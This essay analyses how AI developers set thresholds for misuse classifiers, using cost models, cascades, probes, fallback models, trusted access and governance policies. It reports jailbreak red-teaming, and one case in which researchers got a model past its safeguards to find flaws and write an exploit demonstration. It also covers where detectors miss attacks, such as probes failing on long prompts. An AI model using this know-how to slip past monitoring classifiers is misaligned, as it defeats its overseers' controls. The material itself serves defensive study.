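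Experts first write a set of dangerous requests that represents the path to a particular harm. Members of a red team then try to get answers to them, and the developer records how many answers each person has obtained after each hour of work. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them so and adds a time penalty instead of banning them, since a ban would interrupt the test. A separate team sets the penalty by finding out how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

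The next step converts time into harm. Let *a* be the number of people who attempt the attack each year and *D* the damage from a successful one. Let *f(t)* describe how much time those people are willing to spend, and *p(t)* the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The expected yearly harm is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Safeguards change *p(t)* because progress that took 60 days without them now takes 60 days plus the time spent getting past them. The developer calculates the harm with the safeguarded model, subtracts the harm that would occur without the model, and compares the difference with a limit set in advance.

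Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack that would do $10 billion of damage if it succeeded. With an unguarded model, 60 days of work gives an attacker a 10% chance of success. Four of the ten would persist that long, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.4 a year. If safeguards add another 60 days and only one person would persist for all 120, the expected number falls to 0.1. If the expected number would be 0.05 without any model, the safeguards reduce the expected damage attributable to the model from $3.5 billion a year to $500 million. The developer could rerun the test at a lower threshold, see how many more days that adds, and weigh the reduction in harm against the extra false blocks.

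Unlike recall alone, this gives a company a reason to prefer one minimum to another. It also accounts for repeated attempts, because the red team keeps trying. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, all safeguards suddenly failed, and the risk took three months to exceed the limit. On those example figures, a company that can repair its safeguards or restrict access within a month would be fast enough.

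But they call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The uncertainty is greatest in *a* and *D*, which also made the cost rule unusable. The model covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, not state weapons programs, and it suits attacks that take weeks of help much better than harms that need only a few answers. I would trust it more for comparing two thresholds than for showing that either is safe.

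### Anthropic's four categories for cybersecurity

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories that reflect the severity of the harm but don't quantify it. In the table below, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of a water supply, hiding malware from antivirus software | Block all |
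| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, studying how existing malware works | Allow |

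A request falls in the prohibited category mainly because it helps attackers far more than defenders. High-risk requests are part of a security professional's ordinary work, and only the person's identity and authorisation distinguish that work from a crime. A classifier that reads only the text usually can't detect either.

The low-risk category overlaps heavily with the safety margin. Anthropic isn't very worried about these requests themselves, but blocks many of them to catch more of the high-risk ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin also helps protect against minor jailbreaks, because someone who finds one often gets answers only to requests within the margin, which were probably harmless anyway.

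Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The cost rule supports a larger margin, since a miss can do more damage when the model is more capable. But Anthropic doesn't state a minimum recall or how much weight it gives a miss, so outsiders can't judge whether the margin is the right size.

The scheme also depends on what attackers could do without the model. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It concluded the bypass had exposed no unique capability.

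Anthropic includes this test in a draft scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating combines how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily they can use it, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0, whatever the other three factors are. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have rated as severe in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw. Today it would rate 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

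This fits the cost rule, because blocking an answer prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same answer elsewhere in a minute. The test's weakness is that competitors help set the baseline. When one company releases a model with loose safeguards, that model's capabilities become widely available, and every other company can lower its estimate of the harm from a miss. Each of those decisions may be reasonable, but together they let the least careful company loosen everyone's classifiers.

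### Different certainty for different actions

The severity of the response matters as much as the severity of the harm. Take a fraud that would cost $50,000. If a wrongful fallback costs the user 10 cents, the company should use fallback when the probability of fraud is above one in 500,000. If a wrongful ban costs $1,000, it should ban the user above about 2%. If a wrongful police report costs $100,000 in legal fees and distress, it should report the user only above 67%.

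These figures treat each action as the only one available. If a fallback has already kept the dangerous answer from the user, a ban prevents only what that user would have done later, so it requires more than 2% certainty.

In the system that Clymer and colleagues describe, a classifier immediately blocks a single harmful request. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban. The company reports a user to the authorities only in egregious cases, after a person has reviewed the record. Because each step uses more evidence than the one before, a company can set a low threshold for blocking without reporting thousands of innocent people.

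Apple designed an extreme version of this in 2021, to detect images of child sexual abuse in its iCloud photo storage. The system would have compared a digital fingerprint of each uploaded photo with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Nothing would have happened until an account had about 30 matches, and Apple's servers couldn't have counted the matches before then. Human reviewers would then have looked at low-resolution copies of the matching photos before Apple disabled the account and reported it to a child-safety organisation.

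Apple (2021) reported that the system made 3 false matches in a test on 100 million ordinary photographs. To set the threshold, Apple assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times higher, and a photo library larger than any that existed. It then chose a threshold of 30 matches, which kept the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, a user with a million photos would expect one false match, and 30 would be almost impossible if the matches were independent. They might not be, because someone who took 30 nearly identical pictures of the same scene could get 30 false matches at once, and the human review was meant to catch such cases.

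Such certainty reduced recall. Apple's system would never have reported someone with 20 known images, or someone with thousands of new ones. Apple accepted those misses even though the harm was among the worst possible, because a false accusation would also have been terrible and because it wanted to learn nothing about innocent users' photos.

A false-positive rate of one in a trillion did not satisfy critics of Apple's plan. Apple postponed it after protests that included a petition with more than 60,000 signatures, according to the digital-rights group EFF, and abandoned it in December 2022. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) reports the reasons Apple later gave. The company feared that the tool would give attackers new openings and create demand to search for other kinds of content, such as political activity, and the false-positive rate had no bearing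 on either concern.

### Objections to stricter thresholds for severe harms

Blocking can also lead to deaths. A vaccine researcher may have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to stop. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. The same problem arises in computer security, where a defender whose request is blocked may leave a vulnerability unfixed. Fortune quoted a critic of Fable 5's limits on AI research who argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific and technological progress.

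The objection is right that $0.50 is too low. Suppose one in a million false blocks in biology delays a treatment and leads to a death, and the company values a life at $10 million. The average false block then costs $10.50. With one dangerous request every ten days, the recall with the lowest cost in the earlier table falls from 99% to 90%. So the benefits of research can justify a noticeably higher threshold, even for a catastrophic harm. They don't justify removing the classifier, and a fallback that still helps the researcher lowers the cost of each false block. Anthropic also argues that the alternative to blocking biology so broadly was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months.

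This objection applies more strongly to the minimum-recall approach than to the cost rule, because the minimum-recall approach allows any number of false blocks as long as the recall target is met. To limit them, a company can also set a maximum false-positive rate. If no threshold satisfies both limits, the company needs a better classifier or a less capable model.

A company can compare thresholds even if nobody can put a price on a catastrophe that has never happened. If estimates of the damage from a miss run from $1 million to $1 billion, the cost rule gives thresholds from one in 2 million to one in 2 billion, but the company can look for a choice that is never much more expensive than the best one. In the earlier table, 95% recall costs at most $20,000 a day more than the best choice in any column, compared with $190,500 for 99% recall and $255,000 for 90%. These numbers are invented,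 and real ones might favour a different choice, but the company can make the same comparison without knowing which column applies to it.

Apple itself raises the hardest objection to answer, that a category created for the worst harms can expand. Almost any topic has some connection to a catastrophe, and a company may have its own reasons to call a topic dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers also block help with developing competing AI models, a case where safety and commercial interest are hard to separate.

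Publishing the categories with examples, as Anthropic has done for cybersecurity, at least lets outsiders object to a particular entry. The test of what a model adds to existing tools can justify removing entries as well as keeping them out, if somebody repeats it as other models improve. Apple went further and gave up sole control of its list by counting a fingerprint only if child-safety organisations under at least two governments had each submitted it. An AI company could not copy that directly, because a list of known images is much easier to agree on than a definition of dangerous biology, but it could require outside experts to approve any new category before its classifiers start blocking it.

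## Making false alarms cheaper so that more harm can be caught

If a company makes each false block cheaper, it can lower the threshold under the cost rule and get higher recall. In the biology example with one dangerous request every hundred days, 95% recall was cheapest when a false block cost $0.50. At $0.05, 99% recall becomes cheapest. The classifier then blocks 400,000 harmless requests a day instead of 40,000, for the same total cost of $20,000, and the expected cost of misses falls from $25,000 a day to $5,000.

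AI companies can reduce the damage from false alarms by checking suspicious requests a second time before blocking them, answering them with a weaker model, loosening the rules for specialists they have vetted, or paying people to review flagged requests.

### A second check before blocking

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from February 2025, were expensive to run. One classifier read the request and another read the answer. Claude generated their training examples from a "constitution", Anthropic's list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. At Anthropic's invitation, 183 outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early prototype without finding a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing, and Anthropic conceded that such a system might not be practical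 to deploy.

An updated version of the classifiers let through 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written attacks, compared with 86% for a model with no classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

The second generation, which Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026, uses a *cascade*. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. A false positive at the first stage only triggers another check, so the user never notices it. The first stage can therefore flag far more exchanges than a company could reasonably block.

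The first stage of the final system is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

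During a month on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In the running example, the probe would send 5.5 million exchanges a day to the second stage, which would clear all but 50,000.

The paper compares this system with three earlier ones, starting with the team's own version of the 2025 design.

| System | Computing used for screening | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals on live traffic |
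|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final refusal rate is 87% lower than the first generation's 0.38%. But the 0.38% figure was based on about 19 extra refusals, too few to distinguish from chance. The final rate is 32% lower than the rebuilt design's.

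The refusal rate also rose between the last two systems, from 0.036% to 0.050%, which would mean 14,000 more false blocks a day in the running example. The systems guarded different models at different times, so differences in traffic may explain some of the rise. The probe may also have contributed, since it flagged harmless scientific requests more often and its score makes up 55% of the final score on the exchanges it passes on.

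The table's vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems. One discovery in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate from 0.1 to 28 per million, a range that includes the observed rates of the other three systems. The saving in computing is much clearer. The first cascade used 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier alone, although a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier.

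A cascade can't catch an exchange that its first stage doesn't flag. Suppose the probe flags 99% of harmful exchanges and the second stage confirms 91% of those, so recall is 90%. Even if the company lowered the probe's threshold until it flagged every harmful exchange, recall would rise by only about 0.9 points. The remaining misses happen at the second stage, and reducing them would again mean more false blocks.

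Cascades also give companies a new reason to raise a threshold. A single classifier uses the same amount of computing whatever its threshold. In a cascade that starts with a probe, the second stage accounts for nearly all the cost, so a company could roughly halve its screening bill by raising the probe's threshold until half as many exchanges reached the second stage. Users wouldn't complain even if recall fell as a result.

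### Google's weights for misses and false positives

Google DeepMind has built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and this work informed the probes that now run on Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the false-positive rate for ordinary prompts and 5 on the miss rate.

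These weights treat a one-point rise in the false-positive rate as ten times as bad as a one-point rise in the miss rate. Because harmless prompts vastly outnumber harmful ones, a single miss still counts far more than a single false positive. If one prompt in a million is harmful, a point of the false-positive rate covers about a million times as many prompts as a point of the miss rate, so the weights treat a miss as about 100,000 times as bad as a false positive. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the same weights make a miss only about 100 times as bad.

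Harmless questions about cybersecurity got a weight of 2, because the team considered it acceptable to flag them occasionally. The team also left them out of the data it used to set the threshold, so this weight affected only the scoring of the finished classifiers. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of short security questions and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security. Security professionals may be rare enough to make this a sensible compromise, although most of the burden falls on them.

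Kramár and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model, as a classifier. It missed 8.6% of short attacks, the same as the probe. In longer conversations, it missed 13.5% of attacks, compared with 26.3% for the probe. It also missed half as many of the attacks generated by automated red-teaming as the probe did. But it flagged 14.1% of the short security questions, twice as many as the probe.

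The team then combined the probe with Flash. The probe classifies the cases where its score is very low or very high, and Flash classifies the rest. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide and overlapped.

The probe would raise too many false alarms to be used for blocking on its own. A false-positive rate of 0.7% would mean 700,000 false blocks a day in the running example, 14 times as many as Anthropic's cascade.

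Probes can also fail on inputs unlike their training data. A simple probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks in very long ones. One of the team's new designs caught all of those attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The probe the team selected missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked well but multiplied the training cost by 22.

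### A weaker answer instead of a refusal

Some harmless requests will still be flagged after every check. Falling back from the stronger model to a weaker one makes these mistakes less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. The larger the gap between the two models on the user's task, the less this helps.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores that allow a rough comparison of fallback and refusal. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and Opus 5 scored 56.6%. A user switched to Opus 5 would lose about four correct answers in a hundred, while a user who was refused would lose all 61, so fallback does about 7% as much damage as refusal. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks for AI agents, the scores were 52.6% and 29.0%, so fallback does about 45% as much damage.

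If a refusal costs $1.50, fallback costs about 11 cents in the first case and 67 cents in the second. A biologist's flagged request is probably more like the research tasks than the exam questions.

Fallback also prevents less harm than a refusal, since the weaker model may still help an attacker. If Opus gives an attacker half as much help as Fable would, sending a harmful request to Opus prevents half the harm. On the exam figures, a false block does one-fourteenth as much damage as it would with a refusal, but each correct flag prevents half as much harm, so the threshold can fall by a factor of seven. On the research figures, the two effects almost cancel, and the company has little reason to set a lower threshold than it would for refusals. A larger gap in ability between the two models makes fallback prevent more harm, but it also makes false blocks worse for honest users.

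That gap can also close quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives its score on a cybersecurity test as 61.7%. Opus 5.5, which came out within weeks, scored 67.6% on the same test with its safeguards off. An Opus model this capable needs its own classifiers to be a safe fallback, and those may flag the same request again.

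Fallback helps least when it interrupts a long task. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which its safeguards intervened. On the other tests, an Opus model finished the interrupted tasks, but Fable 5.1 still scored lower than Mythos 5.1 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 (55.8% versus 60.9%). If safeguards explain the whole difference, they made Fable 5.1 fail about one in twelve of the tasks it would otherwise have completed.

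Scientists also can't be sure that the same model will handle an analysis each time they run it. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* advises research teams to record the exact model and every fallback, and to repeat important analyses. The AI company's figures on false blocks won't include the research team's extra work.

### Looser rules for people the company has checked

A virologist who needs the stronger model gains little from fallback. Trusted access lets a company loosen its safeguards for such users after checking their identity and purpose. Their requests are among the most likely to trigger false blocks, so exempting them also means that strict safeguards for everyone else block fewer legitimate requests. If verified biologists accounted for nine-tenths of the false blocks in the biology example, exempting them would have the same effect as cutting the cost of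 each false block to a tenth. The best recall for the remaining users would again rise from 95% to 99%.

But exempting accounts also reduces effective recall. If just over 4% of dangerous requests came from exempted accounts, effective recall would fall from 99% back to 95%. The checks therefore have to keep out nearly everyone with harmful aims, unless the company still screens verified users to some extent.

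Anthropic was already exempting some users from its biological and chemical weapons classifiers in May 2025. Staff checked by hand whether each user's organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept its information secure. Anthropic also paid outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials, since someone could use a stolen account to get around the vetting.

The Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, let security professionals apply for this arrangement. In an email to a successful applicant, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic states that it has adjusted the safeguards on the applicant's accounts to allow the uses described in the application. The checks can be quick; a researcher writing for the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports a block in the morning and approval in the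 afternoon. In October, Anthropic replaced the program's single level of access with three and added the Mythos models, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

Biologists have waited longer. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered scientists cheaper access but kept biologists and chemists on Opus models. By then, Anthropic had enrolled the first members of its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Members can use Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research, while the safeguards for other subjects still apply. By November, researchers could apply to join.

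OpenAI runs a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber. On 30 April, OpenAI restricted its security model GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that such programs give AI companies a say in which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that an AI company rejects may lose business to a competitor it accepts.

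Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) gives the clearest figure for the size of restricted access, about 200 organisations in June. That figure covers early partners for Mythos, not members of the verification programs. Anthropic's announcements of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 give no membership numbers.

Many legitimate users can't join. The cybersecurity program excludes people on Anthropic's free plan. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. People who use Claude through another company's product may have nowhere to apply. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the Cursor forum, a user reports that Anthropic blocked most of their prompts and that its application form referred them to Cursor for access. Cursor replied that it was working on verification and would offer it to Enterprise teams first.

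Some members have had to give up privacy to join. An earlier version of Anthropic's rules, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, required members to let Anthropic retain their data, and Anthropic told organisations with a no-retention agreement to set up a separate workspace. Anthropic has since relaxed this for some members, but it still retains data from Mythos models for 30 days by default.

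Being approved doesn't end false blocks either, as some of the April complaints about Opus 4.7 showed.

A company can check someone's identity and employer far more easily than their intentions. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests that came through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The article doesn't report that any of them were in a verification program. But some people in that position would have real qualifications and a real laboratory, so a check limited to those might approve them. Monitoring verified accounts is therefore still useful, even with a much higher threshold for blocking.

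### Paying people to check the flags

Human reviewers could in theory clear every false block. In the running example, reviewing each day's roughly 50,000 flags at five minutes each would take about 4,200 hours. That would require about 520 people working eight-hour shifts seven days a week, or about 730 people working five days a week.

At $40 an hour, each review costs $3.33, more than twice the $1.50 that a false block costs the company. Reviewing every flag would therefore cost more than the mistakes it corrected. Review makes more sense before a ban, because a wrongful ban harms a user far more than a false block does. If one flag in 500 led to a proposed ban, one reviewer could handle nearly all of the 100 proposed bans a day.

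Staffing can also set the threshold directly. Fifty reviewers who spend five minutes on each flag can review 4,800 a day. A company that insists on reviewing every flag would have to raise the threshold until the number of flags fell by about 90%, no matter how harmful the missed cases were. If traffic doubled, the company would have to hire more reviewers, spend less time on each flag, or raise the threshold again.

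There is little public evidence that this has happened at an AI company. The closest case in this area is Meta, which left flagged ads from some Chinese agencies online until a person had reviewed them. This didn't change the score at which Meta flagged an ad, but it meant that a shortage of reviewers would give scammers more time. If a company instead blocks first and reviews later, a backlog prolongs its false blocks.

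A chatbot user won't wait hours for a reviewer, so an automated system has to make the first decision. Reviewers can then decide what to do about the account. Companies can also use a classifier to choose which exchanges reviewers read, as Anthropic did when it searched its contractors' exchanges, but the reviewers then don't see any harm the classifier misses.

Anthropic now plans to have its customers do some of the review. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 of them, a business keeps its data in its own cloud storage and by default does any human review itself. Anthropic presents this mainly as a privacy measure. A bank's reviewers may also judge its employees' requests better than outsiders could, because they can find out what an employee was working on. But the bank pays for reviewing false positives, so Anthropic has less to gain from reducing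 them. Reviewers who see only one company's traffic are also less likely to notice an attacker who tries the same thing at several companies.

### Lower costs and shifted costs

Cheaper false blocks can help even when a company ignores most of the harm from misses. The table below shows the recall that would minimize the company's costs in the biology example, again with one dangerous request every hundred days and assuming the company bears the full cost of each false block.

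| Share of the harm from misses that the company bears | Best recall at $0.50 per false block | Best recall at $0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% | 95% |
| 1% | 80% | 90% |

If a company bears only a tenth of the harm from misses, cutting the cost of a false block tenfold leads it to choose 95% recall, the same as a company that bears all of the harm and faces the original cost. Better design can therefore counteract commercial pressure without a new law or a change in the company's motives.

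The best evidence that false alarms can be made less disruptive comes from cascades, in which a second classifier checks the exchanges that the first one finds suspicious. When the second classifier clears an exchange, neither the user nor the company has to deal with a false block. This improvement takes work, and a smaller company might not be able to spare the staff. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards.

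Trusted access may reduce Anthropic's losses from false blocks by more than it reduces the total harm to users. Once a pharmaceutical company has verified access, Anthropic no longer risks losing that account over false blocks. A student or independent researcher who can't get verified is still harmed as much by each false block, and may be blocked more often if Anthropic then lowers the threshold for everyone else. These users also have less influence than the large customers who have stopped complaining. If Anthropic counted only its own losses, it would underestimate the harm from false blocks.

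A narrow definition of false positives can hide harm to users in the same way. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards because the model was more capable, and expected that margin to keep blocking some benign requests. In the same passage, it reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but defined them as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, a harmless request that Anthropic blocks on purpose isn't a false positive, even though the block hurts the user as much as an accidental one would.

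## Who chooses the threshold

Someone at Anthropic decided that a harmless request blocked on purpose doesn't count as a false positive, and everyone who reads the company's false-positive rate relies on that choice. People throughout an AI company make choices like this, and so do customers and governments. Few see both the harmless requests that get blocked and the harmful ones that get through, and many leave no record that others can check.

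### Engineers and product managers

Safeguards engineers see most of the evidence, including red-team results and the spread of scores on live traffic. The technical settings they choose can involve value judgements, such as the weights Google's researchers gave the two kinds of error in their Gemini probes, or Anthropic's flagging limit of 0.1% of *WildChat*. Both teams published these numbers, so outsiders can argue with them. But an engineer who adjusts a threshold on a running service may record only the new setting in a configuration file, without noting how it affected recall.

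Product managers see complaints, abandoned conversations and lost sales, and they are usually responsible for usage and revenue. They can influence a threshold without setting it themselves. Suppose a manager asks the safeguards team to halve false blocks within a month. Building a better classifier may take longer than that, so the team raises the threshold, which takes a minute. The planning document records the target but no decision to miss more harm, because nobody made one. Managers can also restrict enforcement by capping how much revenue it can cost, as Meta's did.

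A user's history can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules. The cost rule supports this. If such a user is 100 times as likely as others to send a harmful request, a score that means a one-in-10,000 chance of harm for the average user means about a one-in-100 chance for this one. But if the classifier's own flags count as violations, a virologist with a few false flags could get a stricter filter, which would produce more false flags and keep the filter in place. Someone has to read the first few flags to prevent this.

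### What executives approve

The three leading American AI companies have policies that assign decisions about safeguards against the most severe harms to senior people. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires a report on catastrophic risks every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and what it means for deployment. They then send their decision, the report and colleagues' criticisms of it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust has also been able to request an outside review since April.

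For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", but it gives no recall or false-positive rate and names no test for comparing them. The nearest published figure, the 4.4% of machine-written attacks that the 2025 system let through, is a poor guide to newer attacks. Still, the promise sets a minimum that a product manager can't openly go below, and there is no matching limit on false blocks. The promise doesn't cover cyberattacks, which have no row of their own in the policy's table of safeguards.

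Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A board committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and turning that phrase into an error rate takes judgement.

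OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It is also unclear who will apply it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*, The Next Web).

OpenAI's executives have accepted real costs under this framework. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the highest risk level for cyberattacks, and that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Later in August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), eWeek reported. These pauses show that commercial pressure doesn't always determine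 OpenAI's decisions, though they concerned how OpenAI handled its own models, not whether it blocked paying customers.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, allows a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability to be released publicly only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. It doesn't specify who makes that decision. It may be the Launch Review forum, which Google (2026) says approves model releases. Google DeepMind mentions refusal rates and resistance to jailbreaks as possible evidence but sets no minimum for either. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new governance section, a single paragraph, as thin.

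All three companies can consider rivals' behaviour in their decisions. Google DeepMind may treat the existence of an equally capable public model with weaker safeguards as a reason to accept a risk. Fortune (2025) reported that an update to OpenAI's framework could allow it to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. But when a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. This precaution is sensible because the argument, though sometimes right, always suits a company that wants to go ahead.

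These policies mostly govern releases and periodic assessments, while a threshold can change many times in between. Anthropic commits to reporting noteworthy changes in its safeguards, but generally in a later risk report, which could be months away. When Google DeepMind makes "material updates" to a safety case (its written argument that a model is safe enough), it sends them back to its governance function. Somebody has to decide what is noteworthy or material. A change that lowers recall from 90% to 88% may seem to be neither, but ten changes of that size would lower it to 70%.

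Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board hears about these reports every quarter. An outside firm checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its procedures. But an engineer who notices a drop in recall can report a breach only if the classifier has become weaker than the 2025 version, which is hard to show without an agreed test. Anthropic acknowledges that work on safeguards can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

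### Settings that most customers never change

A business that builds on another company's model can often set its own threshold. Google advises developers to adjust it until they get the balance of misses and false positives they want, and to review cases where the filter blocks too much. Google also says that its Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, gave higher scores at launch to comments that mentioned certain identity groups. A developer who checked only the overall error rates would not have noticed the difference.

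The big cloud services gave customers different amounts of control over their safety filters in 2025. Microsoft Azure's filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm blocked anything of medium severity or worse by default. Customers could adjust that level but needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. On Amazon Bedrock, customers set up the content filters themselves and chose a strength for each category, from none to high. Developers using Google's Gemini API could loosen or switch off its adjustable filters, but not its protections against child sexual abuse material. Cloud companies revise such settings often, so these may have changed.

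Gemini's default filters became looser over successive models. On early models, they blocked content with a medium or higher probability of harm. With the updated Gemini 1.5 models of September 2024, Google stopped applying the adjustable filters by default and left developers to decide which ones they needed. This doesn't prove that more harm got through, because newer models may refuse more of the dangerous requests on their own. To find out, Google would have to measure the recall of the model and its filter together, before and after the change.

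The provider chooses the threshold for every customer who keeps the default. Suppose 10,000 businesses use a filter and 9,500 never open its settings. If the provider raises the default threshold so that the filter blocks less, the change applies to all 9,500, though none of them chose it. The other 500 may have good reasons for their choices, but they mainly see complaints from their own users. If a shop's chatbot helps someone write a convincing scam, the shop will probably never hear from the victim.

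When two companies share the decision, each can also avoid responsibility more easily. The provider can point out that the customer was free to tighten the filter, and the customer can reply that it used the recommended setting. A provider could prevent this by asking each customer to choose a level at sign-up and recording the answer. That would add a step to sign-up, which product managers tend to dislike.

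### An account that OpenAI banned but didn't report

People at OpenAI apply the company's threshold for telling the police about a user after an automated system has flagged the account. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the account of a teenager in British Columbia who, according to The Decoder, had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some saw "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and wanted to tell the Canadian police, The Next Web (2026) reports, but the company's leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone.

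Fortune (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the employees themselves decided not to alert the authorities. Both accounts draw on the same Wall Street Journal investigation, so they don't settle who made the final decision. Reports also differ on the wording of the threshold. A spokesperson quoted by The Decoder described it as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", while The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes OpenAI's statement as requiring a "credible or imminent plan". A credible plan for an attack next year would meet the second version but not the first.

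The same person carried out a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge on 10 February 2026 (BetaKit, *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). The attack killed eight people and injured 27, according to The Standard.

Nobody at OpenAI knew in June that the attack would happen, and it doesn't show that they misapplied the rule. It came eight months later, so on a strict reading the risk in June wasn't imminent. It is more useful to ask whether the rule was too strict given what OpenAI could have known at the time.

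The cost rule gives a rough answer. Suppose a wrongful report to the police does $100,000 of damage and an attack does $80 million (eight deaths at $10 million each). If a report has a one-in-ten chance of preventing an attack, reporting a real attacker is worth $8 million on average. The company should then report anyone who has more than about a 1.2% chance of attacking, which few people would call a credible and imminent threat.

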